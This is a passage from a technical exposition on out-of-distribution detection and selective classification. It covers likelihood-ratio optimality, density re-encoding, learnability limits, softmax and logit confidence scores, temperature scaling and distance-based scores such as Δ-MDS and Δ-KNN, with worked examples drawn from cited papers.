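$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} \ge k.$$

Assigning costs to the two kinds of error, as Chow did, would change only the threshold $k$.

Training data provide samples from $p_{\text{in}}$ but not from $p_{\text{out}}$, so many detectors estimate $p_{\text{in}}$ and reject inputs where it is low. Ranking inputs by $p_{\text{in}}$ is optimal if $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant, because dividing by a constant doesn't change the ranking. Otherwise, it is optimal only if the ratio $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ rises whenever $p_{\text{in}}$ does. For images, a constant $p_{\text{out}}$ means that every combination of pixel values is equally likely, and nearly all such images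 look like television static, which few engineers need to detect.

In 2018, several groups found that density scores can fail badly on more realistic shifts. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They trained a generative model, which estimates the probability of an input, on small pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST. The model gave higher probabilities to handwritten digits than to clothes, so its AUROC for detecting the shift was 0.091, far below the 0.5 of random guessing. A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on pictures of house numbers had an AUROC of 0.095.

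The likelihood depended mostly on the background. Its correlation with the share of empty pixels in an image was 0.85, and images of digits have more empty pixels than images of clothes. Ren and colleagues found a similar effect in bacterial DNA, where the likelihood depended heavily on how many of the letters were G or C.

Their remedy was to divide by the likelihood under a second model. They trained this background model on corrupted copies of the training data, usually with 10% to 20% of the pixels or letters changed at random. Suppose each input consists of a background part $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$, generated independently. With $p_0$ for the background model, the log-likelihood ratio is then

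$$\log\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_0(x)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x_B)}{p_0(x_B)} + \log\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x_S)}{p_0(x_S)}.$$

If both models fit the background equally well, the first term on the right is close to zero, which leaves only the meaningful part. The AUROC rose from 0.091 to 0.996 for clothes against digits, from 0.095 to 0.931 for photographs against house numbers, and from 0.626 to 0.755 for known against newly discovered bacteria.

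The lemma makes this score optimal only if $p_0$ gives the same ranking as the true $p_{\text{out}}$ would. Handwritten digits do not look like corrupted pictures of clothes, so the first result shows that a crude denominator can work very well. It does not guarantee the same for other shifts. Ren and colleagues also chose the amount of corruption using shifted data from datasets other than the test sets.

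### Re-encoding the inputs

Density has another weakness, which remains even if the model of $p_{\text{in}}$ is perfect. An engineer can record the same input in different ways, and the density depends on this choice. If $z = f(x)$ is an invertible re-encoding of a single number $x$, then

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Re-encoding the same pictures can change how density ranks them, because density falls where the re-encoding spreads inputs apart and rises where it pushes them together. Suppose the brightness $x$ of a picture lies between 0 and 1 and has density $p_{\text{in}}(x) = 2x$, so brighter pictures rank higher. If the camera records $x^2$ instead, the density becomes $2x/2x = 1$ and all pictures tie. If it records $x^4$, the density becomes $2x/4x^3 = 1/(2x^2)$ and darker pictures rank higher.

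The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because the re-encoding divides both densities by the same factor. If shifted pictures have the density $p_{\text{out}}(x) = 2(1-x)$, the ratio is $x/(1-x)$ whether the camera records $x$, $x^2$ or $x^4$.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) proved in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, under mild conditions, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible re-encoding in which each input's density equals its score. Even if the encoded data must follow a fixed distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, in two or more dimensions some re-encoding preserves that distribution but swaps the densities of a chosen normal input and a chosen anomaly.

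Cameras and image processing make similar encoding choices in ordinary use, though not to fool a detector. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, an image consists almost entirely of near-black pixels, with a few white ones. A person would call the white pixels unusual, but a perfect density model flags only the pixels of one dark grey, because the near-black pixels are spread over many shades and the white ones are concentrated in a few.

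This argument applies to continuous inputs. An invertible recoding of DNA letters does not change the probability of a sequence, so the argument cannot explain the poor result on bacteria. The missing $p_{\text{out}}$ is enough to explain that result. Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios because ratios make their assumption about anomalies explicit, but they point out that the denominator is still a guess about what anomalies look like.

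### When the shift could go either way

A guess that is right for one shift can be wrong for another. Suppose in-distribution inputs follow $N(0,1)$, the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If shifted inputs follow $N(1,1)$, the log-likelihood ratio is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} = -\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(x-1)^2}{2} = \frac12 - x,$$

so the smallest values of $x$ are the safest. If shifted inputs follow $N(-1,1)$ instead, the log-likelihood ratio is $\frac12 + x$ and the largest values are the safest. The two optimal rankings are exact opposites, so no score is best for both shifts.

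An engineer who considers both shifts equally likely could use an equal mixture of the two as $p_{\text{out}}$. The ratio is then

$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} = \frac{2\sqrt{e}}{e^{x}+e^{-x}},$$

which falls as $x$ moves away from 0 in either direction. The best ranking for the mixture is therefore by $|x|$, with the smallest values safest. The table below gives the share of shifted inputs that each score catches when the threshold rejects 5% of in-distribution inputs.

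| Safest inputs | Shift to +1 | Shift to −1 | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest $x$ | 26% | 0.4% | 13% |
| Largest $x$ | 0.4% | 26% | 13% |
| Smallest $\lvert x\rvert$ | 17% | 17% | 17% |

Ranking by $|x|$ catches fewer shifted inputs than the best score for either shift alone, but it avoids the near-total failure that comes from guessing the wrong direction. It stops being optimal if the shares in the mixture change. If 90% of shifted inputs come from $N(1,1)$ and 10% from $N(-1,1)$, the best score ranks inputs by their distance from −1.10, so an input at −1.10 is less likely to be shifted than one at 0.

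Real shifts can go in far more than two directions. Methods based on p-values avoid specifying $p_{\text{out}}$, but they cannot be best against every shift either.

### Estimating the ratio with proxy outliers

An engineer who has examples of shifted inputs can estimate the ratio without estimating either density. The usual way is to train a second classifier to tell in-distribution inputs from shifted ones. With equal numbers of both, the ideal output for an input $x$ is the probability

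$$t(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)},$$

and $t(x)/(1-t(x))$ is the likelihood ratio. Unequal numbers only multiply the ratio by a constant, which does not affect the ranking.

Examples of the actual shift are rarely available in advance, so engineers use substitutes called proxy outliers, such as images from another dataset. If the proxies have density $q$, the classifier learns $p_{\text{in}}/q$ instead of $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$, and the log of its score differs from the log of the optimal score by $\log(p_{\text{out}}/q)$. This can change the ranking of inputs unless the difference is the same for all of them. In the Gaussian example, proxies at +1 give an AUROC of 0.76 if the real shift is to +1 and 0.24 if it is to −1.

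Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to limit this damage in a system that finds unknown objects on roads. They used street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset as in-distribution data. To make proxy outliers, they cut objects out of everyday photographs in the COCO dataset and pasted them into the street scenes at random sizes and positions. A pretrained vision network, which they left unchanged, turned each small patch of an image into 1,024 numbers. They then trained a small classifier to tell patches of pasted objects from the rest.

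They compared a standard classifier with an evidential one, which outputs an amount of evidence for each side, $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{out}}$. With higher values meaning safer, its score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1+e_{\text{in}}(x)}{1+e_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

The score stays near 1 when there is little evidence for either side, as there should be for inputs unlike any in training. A standard classifier can give such inputs an extreme ratio.

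Hölle and colleagues illustrated the difference with two Gaussians, $N(-0.4,1)$ for in-distribution inputs and $N(0.4,1)$ for outliers. Far from the training data, the standard classifier was confident and the evidential one was not. They call this overconfident extrapolation, but the confidence is justified for these two distributions, because an input at $x = 6$ is an outlier with probability 0.992. The evidential score is a worse estimate of the ratio there, and its lower confidence can help only if the real outliers differ from the proxies.

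They do differ on roads, and caution helped. The table compares the two classifiers by false positive rate and average precision. The false positive rate is the share of known pixels that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. Average precision is higher for better rankings.

| | False positive rate, standard | False positive rate, evidential | Average precision, standard | Average precision, evidential |
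|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of five benchmarks | 4.41% | 2.50% | 87.41% | 90.91% |
| Lost and Found (no known objects) | 6.63% | 1.20% | 73.67% | 80.90% |

The gain was largest on Lost and Found, whose boxes and pallets look very different from the pasted objects. This fits the idea that caution helps most where the proxies are poor, although five benchmarks is a small sample. Better proxies may matter as much as a better classifier. UNO, a rival system, had a higher average precision, 94.24% over the four benchmarks with results for it, but its developers used more varied outliers and additional street scenes.

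An earlier result shows that two estimates based on similar proxies can behave very differently. Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell pictures of clothes from corrupted copies. In principle, it estimates the same kind of ratio as their pair of generative models. When they tested both methods on digits, the classifier had an average AUROC of 0.455 and the generative models had 0.994. Digits resemble neither clothes nor corrupted clothes, so the classifier had no training examples of how to rank them. Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned features that detect corruption but do not generalise to other shifts.

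### What in-distribution data cannot guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that, in general, no algorithm can learn to detect every shift from in-distribution data alone, without proxies. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough in-distribution examples, comes arbitrarily close to the best detector in its class. The number of examples it needs must not depend on which distributions it faces. If every pair of distributions is possible, detection is not learnable for any class that contains at least two different detectors.

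To see why, suppose in-distribution inputs are uniform between 0 and 2 and shifted ones are uniform between 1 and 3. The best detector accepts the overlap between 1 and 2 if 20% of all inputs are shifted, but rejects it if 80% are. The training examples look the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot return the best detector in both.

In this example, the algorithm lacks only the right threshold. The likelihood ratio is 1 throughout the overlap, however many inputs are shifted, so the best ranking does not change. But rankings are not learnable in general either. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold or on the share of shifted inputs. The result applies to any class with two scores that put some pair of inputs in opposite orders, as $x$ and $-x$ do in the Gaussian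 example.

In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) extended the impossibility result to selectors that should reject both likely errors and shifted inputs. Theorem 3 covers any class of selective classifiers with at least two different selectors. It shows that no algorithm using only labelled in-distribution data is guaranteed, for every pair of distributions, to come arbitrarily close to the best selective classifier while accepting the required share of in-distribution inputs.

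These theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible shift. A detector trained only on in-distribution data can still work well on a particular shift, and many do on standard benchmarks. A guarantee is also possible under further assumptions. Fang and colleagues considered the case where there are only finitely many possible in-distribution distributions. They showed that detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single detector can come arbitrarily close to the lowest error on in-distribution inputs and on every possible kind of shifted input at once.

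Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for weaker assumptions and allowed the number of examples to depend on the distributions. Detection may still not be learnable, even if no input can come from both distributions. It is learnable if every possible shifted input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible in-distribution input. The detector can then accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example, since nothing that close can be shifted. With enough examples, it accepts nearly all in-distribution inputs.

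This rule is a nearest-neighbour score with a fixed threshold, so the result gives one condition under which such a score is safe to use. Real data may not meet this condition. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real distributions are fully separate, and note that adding even slight Gaussian noise to images makes the distributions overlap.

More data can replace such assumptions. Franc and colleagues add a sample of unlabelled inputs from the deployed system, which are a mixture of in-distribution and shifted inputs. If a share $\rho$ of them is shifted, their density is $p_U = \rho\,p_{\text{out}} + (1-\rho)\,p_{\text{in}}$, and

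$$\frac{p_U(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \rho\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} + (1-\rho).$$

The left-hand side rises whenever $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ does. A classifier trained to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs can therefore recover the optimal ranking for shift detection, even though nobody has marked which deployment inputs are shifted. The wildlife park's engineers could use a few weeks of unlabelled pictures from all the cameras as the deployment inputs. The ranking would be right for the shift caused by the night cameras, but it might not be right for later changes at the park.

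## When softmax and logit scores are optimal

The classifier's own output may be enough to separate right answers from wrong ones, whereas the best shift detector depends on inputs that an engineer may never have seen. Theorem 1 of Heng and Soh gives conditions under which MSP, the largest softmax probability, and RLog, the gap between the two largest logits, rank inputs in the same order as $p_c/p_w$. The MSP condition is much stronger than calibration in the usual sense, and RLog requires the MSP condition and another.

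### MSP as a function of the likelihood ratio

Write $d_1 \ge d_2 \ge \dots$ for the softmax values of an input in descending order, so that MSP is $d_1$. Suppose that $d_1$ equals $P(\text{correct} \mid x)$ at every input $x$. The odds $d_1/(1-d_1)$ are then the likelihood ratio $\Lambda = p_c(x)/p_w(x)$ times the constant $c = \pi/(1-\pi)$, so

$$d_1 = \frac{c\,\Lambda}{1 + c\,\Lambda}.$$

This rises strictly with $\Lambda$, so MSP is Neyman–Pearson optimal.

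The premise requires only that the top softmax value equal the true probability that the classifier's answer is right. The other softmax values can be wrong, and so can the chosen label. The premise is also stronger than necessary, because only the order of the inputs matters. If the top value were the square root of the true probability, the classifier would be overconfident almost everywhere, with a value of 0.8 when it was right 64% of the time, but MSP would still rank its answers in the correct order.

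### Calibrated on average

Version 2 of Heng and Soh's paper assumed only that the classifier is calibrated in the usual sense, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Its proof then treated MSP as equal to the probability of a correct answer on each individual input, which does not follow from calibration. Version 3 assumes this equality at every input, as above.

Suppose a classifier has an MSP of 0.8 on each of 100 sharp pictures and 100 blurred ones, and it gets 95 of the sharp pictures and 65 of the blurred ones right. It is right on 160 of the 200 pictures, so the score of 0.8 is correct on average. But the likelihood ratio is 4.75 for sharp pictures and 0.46 for blurred ones. At 50% coverage, a selector that used the likelihood ratio would accept only the sharp pictures and have a selective risk of 5%. MSP is the same for both kinds, so a selector that used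 it would have an expected risk of 20% at the same coverage.

A calibrated score can also put inputs in the wrong order. If the classifier has an MSP of 0.9 on some drawings and gets 90% of them right, it is still calibrated, but MSP ranks the drawings ahead of the sharp pictures.

Stricter definitions of calibration do not close this gap. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) distinguishes three versions, which apply to the predicted class's probability, each class's probability separately, or all class probabilities jointly. All three compare outcomes among inputs with the same scores, so if the sharp and blurred pictures have identical softmax outputs, even joint calibration allows their accuracies to differ.

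Average calibration, where a share $s$ of the answers with MSP equal to $s$ are right, gives the weaker guarantee that MSP is the best possible ranking for a selector that uses only MSP. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, proved the corresponding result for yes-or-no decisions: the best rule that uses only a given score recalibrates the score and applies the threshold determined by the costs.

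The two kinds of calibration also behave differently under covariate shift. Suppose the chance of a right answer on each picture stays the same, but blurred pictures now make up 80% of those with an MSP of 0.8. The classifier is then right on only 71% of the pictures with that MSP, so it is no longer calibrated even on average. If MSP had equalled the chance of a right answer on each picture, it would have stayed calibrated however the mix of pictures changed.

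### Measuring the grouping loss

Grouping loss is the extra error from giving the same score to inputs with different true probabilities. For squared error, it is the variance of the true probability among inputs with the same score. In the picture example, the true probabilities are 0.95 and 0.65 around a mean of 0.80, so the grouping loss is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. The score's total squared error is 0.16. The other 0.1375 comes from uncertainty that remains even when the true probabilities are known, and none of the error comes from miscalibration.

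Nobody can observe the true probability for a single photograph, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated a lower bound on grouping loss. They grouped inputs with similar scores, then used a decision tree on the network's features to divide each group into regions. They measured the accuracy in each region on data that the tree had not used. Differences in accuracy between regions indicate grouping loss, after corrections for chance and for treating similar scores as equal. The method can't detect differences within a region, so the estimate is only a lower bound.

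They applied this to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes. After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny was right on average at each score, but it was strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in another. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet images. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on topics it had not been trained on, but they found no evidence of it on familiar topics.

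Theorem 1's premise therefore seems most doubtful under covariate shift, the setting that Heng and Soh study. The results on familiar data are encouraging, but they do not establish the premise even for that data, because the lower bound can be near zero when the regions miss differences. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same method to language models' confidence in their answers.

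Grouping loss harms a selector only when it changes a decision. Suppose a rejection costs 1 and an error costs 10. The selector should then accept inputs with at least a 90% chance of a right answer. Rejecting all the sharp and blurred pictures costs 1 per picture, and accepting them all costs 2. Accepting only the sharp ones costs 0.75, but no rule based on MSP can separate them from the blurred ones. If an error costs only 2, the selector should accept every input with at least a 50% chance of a right answer. Both kinds of picture meet that threshold, so the grouping loss does no harm.

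Recalibration does not remove the problem. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a strictly increasing correction keeps the ranking, and that one that puts scores into a few bins adds ties.

To check the premise, Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second model to predict the classifier's errors from its inputs or features. If this model predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence is missing usable information. In experiments on tabular data about credit defaults and bank marketing, *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) found that such models gained more when the original classifier was worse calibrated within subgroups. If the second model gains nothing, the premise may hold, or the second model may be too weak.

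### RLog and the remaining classes

RLog can be written in terms of softmax values, because $d_1/d_2 = e^{l^{(1)}-l^{(2)}}$. Let $L = 1 - d_1 - d_2$ be the probability that the classifier gives to all classes below the top two. Since $1-d_1 = d_2 + L$,

$$\text{RLog} = \log\frac{d_1}{d_2} = \log\frac{d_1}{1-d_1} + \log\left(1+\frac{L}{d_2}\right).$$

If MSP is the true probability of a correct answer, the first term on the right is the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant. With two classes, $L = 0$ and the extra term vanishes, so RLog is exactly optimal. With more classes, the extra term varies from input to input and can change the ranking.

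Suppose a classifier gives a close-up photograph 0.60 for its top class, 0.39 for the next and 0.01 for the rest, and gives a distant shot 0.50 for the top class and 0.10 for each of five others. MSP ranks the close-up first, but RLog ranks the distant shot first, with a score of 1.61 against 0.43. The log-odds of the distant shot are zero, so its whole RLog score comes from the extra term. If the softmax values are the true probabilities, RLog ranks an answer with a 50% chance of being right above one with a 60% chance.

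Theorem 1 excludes such cases by assuming that $L$ is much smaller than $d_2$. This makes RLog approximately optimal, although it can still swap inputs whose log-odds are very close. The gap needed to rule out a swap depends on the number of classes, $K$. Each of the $K-2$ remaining classes has a probability of at most $d_2$, so the extra term is at most $\log(K-1)$. For 1,000 classes this is 6.9, and RLog can swap two inputs only if their log-odds differ by less than that. This is a large gap, equivalent to the difference between a 50% and a 99.9% chance of a right answer.

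The assumption can fail even when the classifier is confident. If the top class has 0.99 and ten others have 0.001 each, $L$ is only 0.009, but that is nine times $d_2$. Heng and Soh support the assumption with the high top-5 accuracy of modern classifiers, meaning that the right label is usually among the five most probable. Top-5 accuracy is weak evidence because it doesn't measure how much probability lies below the top two classes. A classifier that gives 0.5 to one class and 0.125 to each of four others could have perfect top-5 accuracy even though $L$ is three times $d_2$.

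The theorem also cannot explain why RLog usually beats MSP in experiments on images. MSP is already optimal under the theorem's assumptions, so RLog can at best match it. Any advantage must come from inputs where the softmax values are wrong.

### Changing the temperature

One way for softmax values to be wrong is that all the logits are too large or too small by the same factor. Temperature scaling, a common method of recalibration, corrects this by dividing every logit by a constant $T$. As *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows, MSP then becomes

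$$\text{MSP}_T = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ge 2} e^{-(l^{(1)}-l^{(j)})/T}}.$$

Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ changes RLog to $(l^{(1)}-l^{(2)})/T$, which leaves its ranking unchanged. With two classes, the sum in the formula has one term, so MSP always ranks inputs in the same order as RLog. With more classes, MSP's ranking can depend on the temperature. At low temperatures, the smallest gap between the top logit and the others dominates the sum, and Liang and colleagues proved that MSP's ranking approaches RLog's as $T$ falls to zero. At high temperatures, all the gaps count, and MSP's ranking approaches a ranking by the average gap.

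Lowering the temperature $T$ from 1 to 0.5 reverses how MSP ranks the close-up and the distant shot. Their MSPs are 0.60 and 0.50 at $T = 1$, and 0.70 and 0.83 at $T = 0.5$, so MSP now ranks them in the same order as RLog.

Liang and colleagues give an example of the problems a wrong temperature can cause. It has four equally common classes, each a Gaussian distribution in the plane, with centres at $(\pm\sqrt2/2, \pm\sqrt2/2)$ and a variance of 0.15 in each direction. The classifier's logit for each class is the dot product of the input with the class centre. The classifier always chooses the most probable class, but its logits are too small. The true posterior is the softmax of the logits divided by 0.15, so MSP would be optimal at $T = 0.15$. The table compares the true probability that the classifier is correct with the two scores at $T = 1$.

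| Input | True $P(\text{correct} \mid x)$ | MSP at $T=1$ | RLog at $T=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| (1.00, 0.28) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| (0.30, 0.30) | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| (1.50, 0.05) | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.07 |

MSP ranks the input at (1.50, 0.05) above the one at (0.50, 0.50), although the classifier is right 62% of the time on the first and 98% on the second. The first input lies almost on the border between two classes but far from the other two, and at this temperature MSP gives too much weight to its distance from those two. RLog depends only on the distance to the nearest border, so it ranks this input last. RLog makes a smaller mistake by ranking (0.30, 0.30) above (1.00, 0.28), because it doesn't account for the second border near (0.30, 0.30).

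RLog would make the same mistake at every temperature. Because of its invariance, an error in the overall scale of the logits doesn't change its ranking, but that ranking can still be wrong, including when the classifier is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. If the sharp and blurred pictures from earlier have identical logits, RLog gives them the same score, as MSP does.

The practical effect of temperature is less clear. Changing it reverses the order of every pair of inputs whose scores cross between the old temperature and the new one. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* argues that it can re-rank only a vanishingly small subset of inputs, those whose scores are equal at some temperature, but that equality only marks the point where two inputs change places. In the Gaussian example, Liang and colleagues found that rescaling the logits visibly changed MSP's risk-coverage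 curve. With three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but barely improved selective classification. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks helped most.

### Classes the classifier has never seen

Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, so under semantic shift MSP can be misleading even if it is exactly right on every input from a known class. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) analysed this case for a single unseen class in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*.

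Let $u(x)$ be the true probability that an input belongs to the unseen class, and let $m(x)$ be the true probability of the most likely known class. A classifier trained perfectly on the known classes learns probabilities that leave out the unseen one, so its MSP is

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \frac{m(x)}{1-u(x)}.$$

The best detector of the unseen class rejects an input when $u(x)$ exceeds some threshold $t$. Substituting the formula for MSP turns this into Lemma 3.2 of Narasimhan and colleagues, apart from how it treats ties: reject when

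$$\text{MSP}(x) > \frac{m(x)}{1-t}.$$

This inequality is the reverse of the usual rule, which rejects when MSP is low. Suppose a classifier is trained only on cats and dogs, and foxes are the unseen class.

| Picture | Fox | Cat | Dog | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red animal in snow | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Grey animal on a sofa | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

With $t = 0.5$, the best detector rejects the animal in the snow and accepts the one on the sofa. A selector based on MSP would reject the animal on the sofa first. The animal in the snow has a high MSP because it is nine times as likely to be a cat as a dog, although it is probably neither.

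This does not mean a selector should generally reject inputs with high MSP. The threshold in the lemma contains $m(x)$, so it differs from input to input, and the softmax output alone is not enough to compute it. If the animal in the snow had a 0.90 chance of being a cat and a 0.10 chance of being a dog, its MSP would still be 0.90 and the best detector would accept it.

The reversal also affects the choice between right and wrong answers. The chance of a right answer, $m(x)$, is 0.09 for the animal in the snow and 0.54 for the one on the sofa. MSP equals this chance when the inputs are only cats and dogs, but not when they include foxes, so the premise of Theorem 1 fails.

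In another example from Narasimhan and colleagues, MSP carries no information. Suppose there are ten known classes, all equally likely for every input. MSP is then always 0.1 and RLog is always zero, whether the chance of the unseen class is 1% or 99%.

Both scores depend only on differences between logits, so they discard any shift shared by all the logits. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, studied the effect of this in systems that rank candidate answers. Discarding the shared shift can help when judging whether the top candidate is right. For patients with very rare diseases, they selected 10% of cases using the gap between the top two scores from Exomiser, a diagnostic tool. Exomiser's top answer was right in 29.0% of the selected cases, compared with 13.3% of all cases. The top score alone was not a usable guide.

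The shared level can matter more when the task is to judge whether any candidate is right. Jiang and colleagues tested this with a system that searches 5,183 scientific abstracts for evidence about a claim. They removed some relevant abstracts so that some claims had no right answer. The gap was the worst of three scores at detecting these claims. But Narasimhan and colleagues show that using the largest logit instead of the gap can also fail on unseen classes.

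Jiang and colleagues also proved that we cannot tell from unlabelled scores whether the top score or the gap will work better. The same argument applies to MSP and RLog. Suppose that at 50% coverage the two scores accept different halves of the inputs. The classifier might be right on exactly the half that MSP accepts, or on exactly the half that RLog accepts. The logits and the overall accuracy would be the same in both cases, so we need labelled examples to choose between the scores.

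## Distance scores built from right and wrong predictions

Labelled examples can be used to choose between two logit scores. They also show where in feature space a classifier tends to be right or wrong. Heng and Soh use this information to build two distance scores, Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN, which don't need calibrated probabilities.

The ordinary Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure how closely an input resembles the training data, including the training examples that the classifier gets wrong. An input in the middle of a cluster of errors can therefore score highly. The optimal score under the lemma is $p_c/p_w$, so a distance score also needs a model of the wrong answers. Heng and Soh run the trained classifier on its labelled training data, split the examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong, and measure a new input's distance to each group.

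### Earlier scores that compare two groups

Jiang, Kim and colleagues also compare two distances in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018). They first drop the training examples in each class that have the fewest close neighbours, since these may be outliers. If the classifier labels a picture "zebra", the trust score is the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class, divided by the distance to the nearest remaining zebra. A score of 2 means the picture is twice as far from the other classes as from the zebras.

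The trust score identified right and wrong answers better than the classifier's own confidence on five benchmark datasets with few features. On images it gave little or no improvement, and Jiang, Kim and colleagues call the result on CIFAR-100 essentially negative. Their theorem shows that a classifier with a high trust score on an input probably agrees with the Bayes classifier there. But the Bayes classifier is often wrong where classes overlap, so a high score does not guarantee that the prediction is likely to be correct. The score compares classes with each other and does not use the classifier's errors.

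Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, had already written the optimal selector as a threshold on the ratio of $p_w$ to $p_c$. A well-trained classifier makes so few errors that there would rarely be enough examples to estimate the two densities, so they used softmax outputs instead. One of their two scores is the sum of the squared softmax values, and the other ranks inputs in the same order as MSP. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) presents a score that is learned from right and wrong predictions, but it too is based on softmax outputs.

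The relative Mahalanobis score already uses a second Gaussian model. It subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data as a background model. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested both scores as shift detectors on 44 ImageNet classifiers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the ordinary Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted 42.5% of shifted images on average, and the relative version 41.8%. So a second model does not help much unless it describes the right alternative.

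### Δ-MDS

Suppose first that the feature vectors $z$ of right answers follow one Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu^c$ and covariance $\Sigma^c$, and those of wrong answers follow another, with mean $\mu^w$ and covariance $\Sigma^w$. In $d$ dimensions, the logarithm of a Gaussian density is

$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac12 (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) - \tfrac12\log\det\Sigma - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

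The first term is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. Write $D_c^2$ and $D_w^2$ for the squared distances to the right and wrong answers. Subtracting one log-density from the other and rearranging gives

$$D_w^2(z) - D_c^2(z) = 2\log\frac{p_c(z)}{p_w(z)} + \log\frac{\det\Sigma^c}{\det\Sigma^w}.$$

The left-hand side is Δ-MDS. The last term is the same for every input, so Δ-MDS ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio. This is Theorem 2 of Heng and Soh.

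For example, suppose there is a single feature, and right answers follow $N(0,1)$ while wrong answers follow $N(2,1)$. Inputs at −1 and 1 are equally far from the centre of the right answers, so distance to that centre alone cannot separate them. Δ-MDS gives a score of 8 at −1 and 0 at 1. The density of right answers is 55 times that of wrong answers at −1, and the two densities are equal at 1.

With $K$ classes, the full procedure is as follows.

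1. Run the classifier on every labelled training example and store the feature vector.
2. Group the vectors by true class, and separate right from wrong answers within each class.
3. Compute a mean for the right answers and one for the wrong answers in each class, then one covariance matrix for all right answers and one for all wrong answers.
4. For a new input, find the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest right-answer mean and to the nearest wrong-answer mean, using the matching covariance matrix for each.
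5. Subtract the first distance from the second.

Theorem 2 does not quite cover this procedure. With many classes, each density is a mixture of Gaussians,

$$p_c(z) = \sum_{i=1}^K w_i^c\, N(z;\mu_i^c,\Sigma^c),$$

where $w_i^c$ is the share of right answers that belong to class $i$, and $p_w$ has the same form. Using the nearest mean keeps only one term of the sum and drops its weight. Losing the other terms does little harm when the classes are far apart, but losing the weights can.

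Suppose a classifier gets 99% of zebras and 60% of antelopes right, and the two species are equally common and far apart in feature space. If right and wrong predictions have the same mean within each species, and all the covariances are equal, Δ-MDS is zero for every picture. The true likelihood ratio is about 25.5 for zebras and 0.39 for antelopes. This difference comes entirely from the weights, which Δ-MDS omits. Adding $2\log w_i^c$ and $2\log w_i^w$ to the corresponding negative squared distances before choosing the largest would restore the difference.

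### Δ-KNN

The nearest-neighbour version avoids the Gaussian assumption. To estimate a density at $z$ from $N$ examples, draw a ball around $z$ that is just large enough to contain $k$ of them. The ball holds a share $k/N$ of the examples, and dividing this share by the ball's volume gives the density estimate

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{N\,V_d\,r_k(z)^d},$$

where $r_k(z)$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest example and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Let $u_k$ be this distance for the $N_c$ right answers and $v_k$ the distance for the $N_w$ wrong ones. Dividing the two estimates cancels $k$ and $V_d$, which leaves

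$$\log\frac{v_k(z)}{u_k(z)} = \frac1d\log\frac{\hat p_c(z)}{\hat p_w(z)} + \frac1d\log\frac{N_c}{N_w}.$$

The left-hand side is the basic form of Δ-KNN, and the last term is again a constant. The right-hand side is $1/d$ times the estimated log-odds of a right answer on the training data, so a score of zero means even odds.

The version that Heng and Soh use in practice averages over several neighbours.

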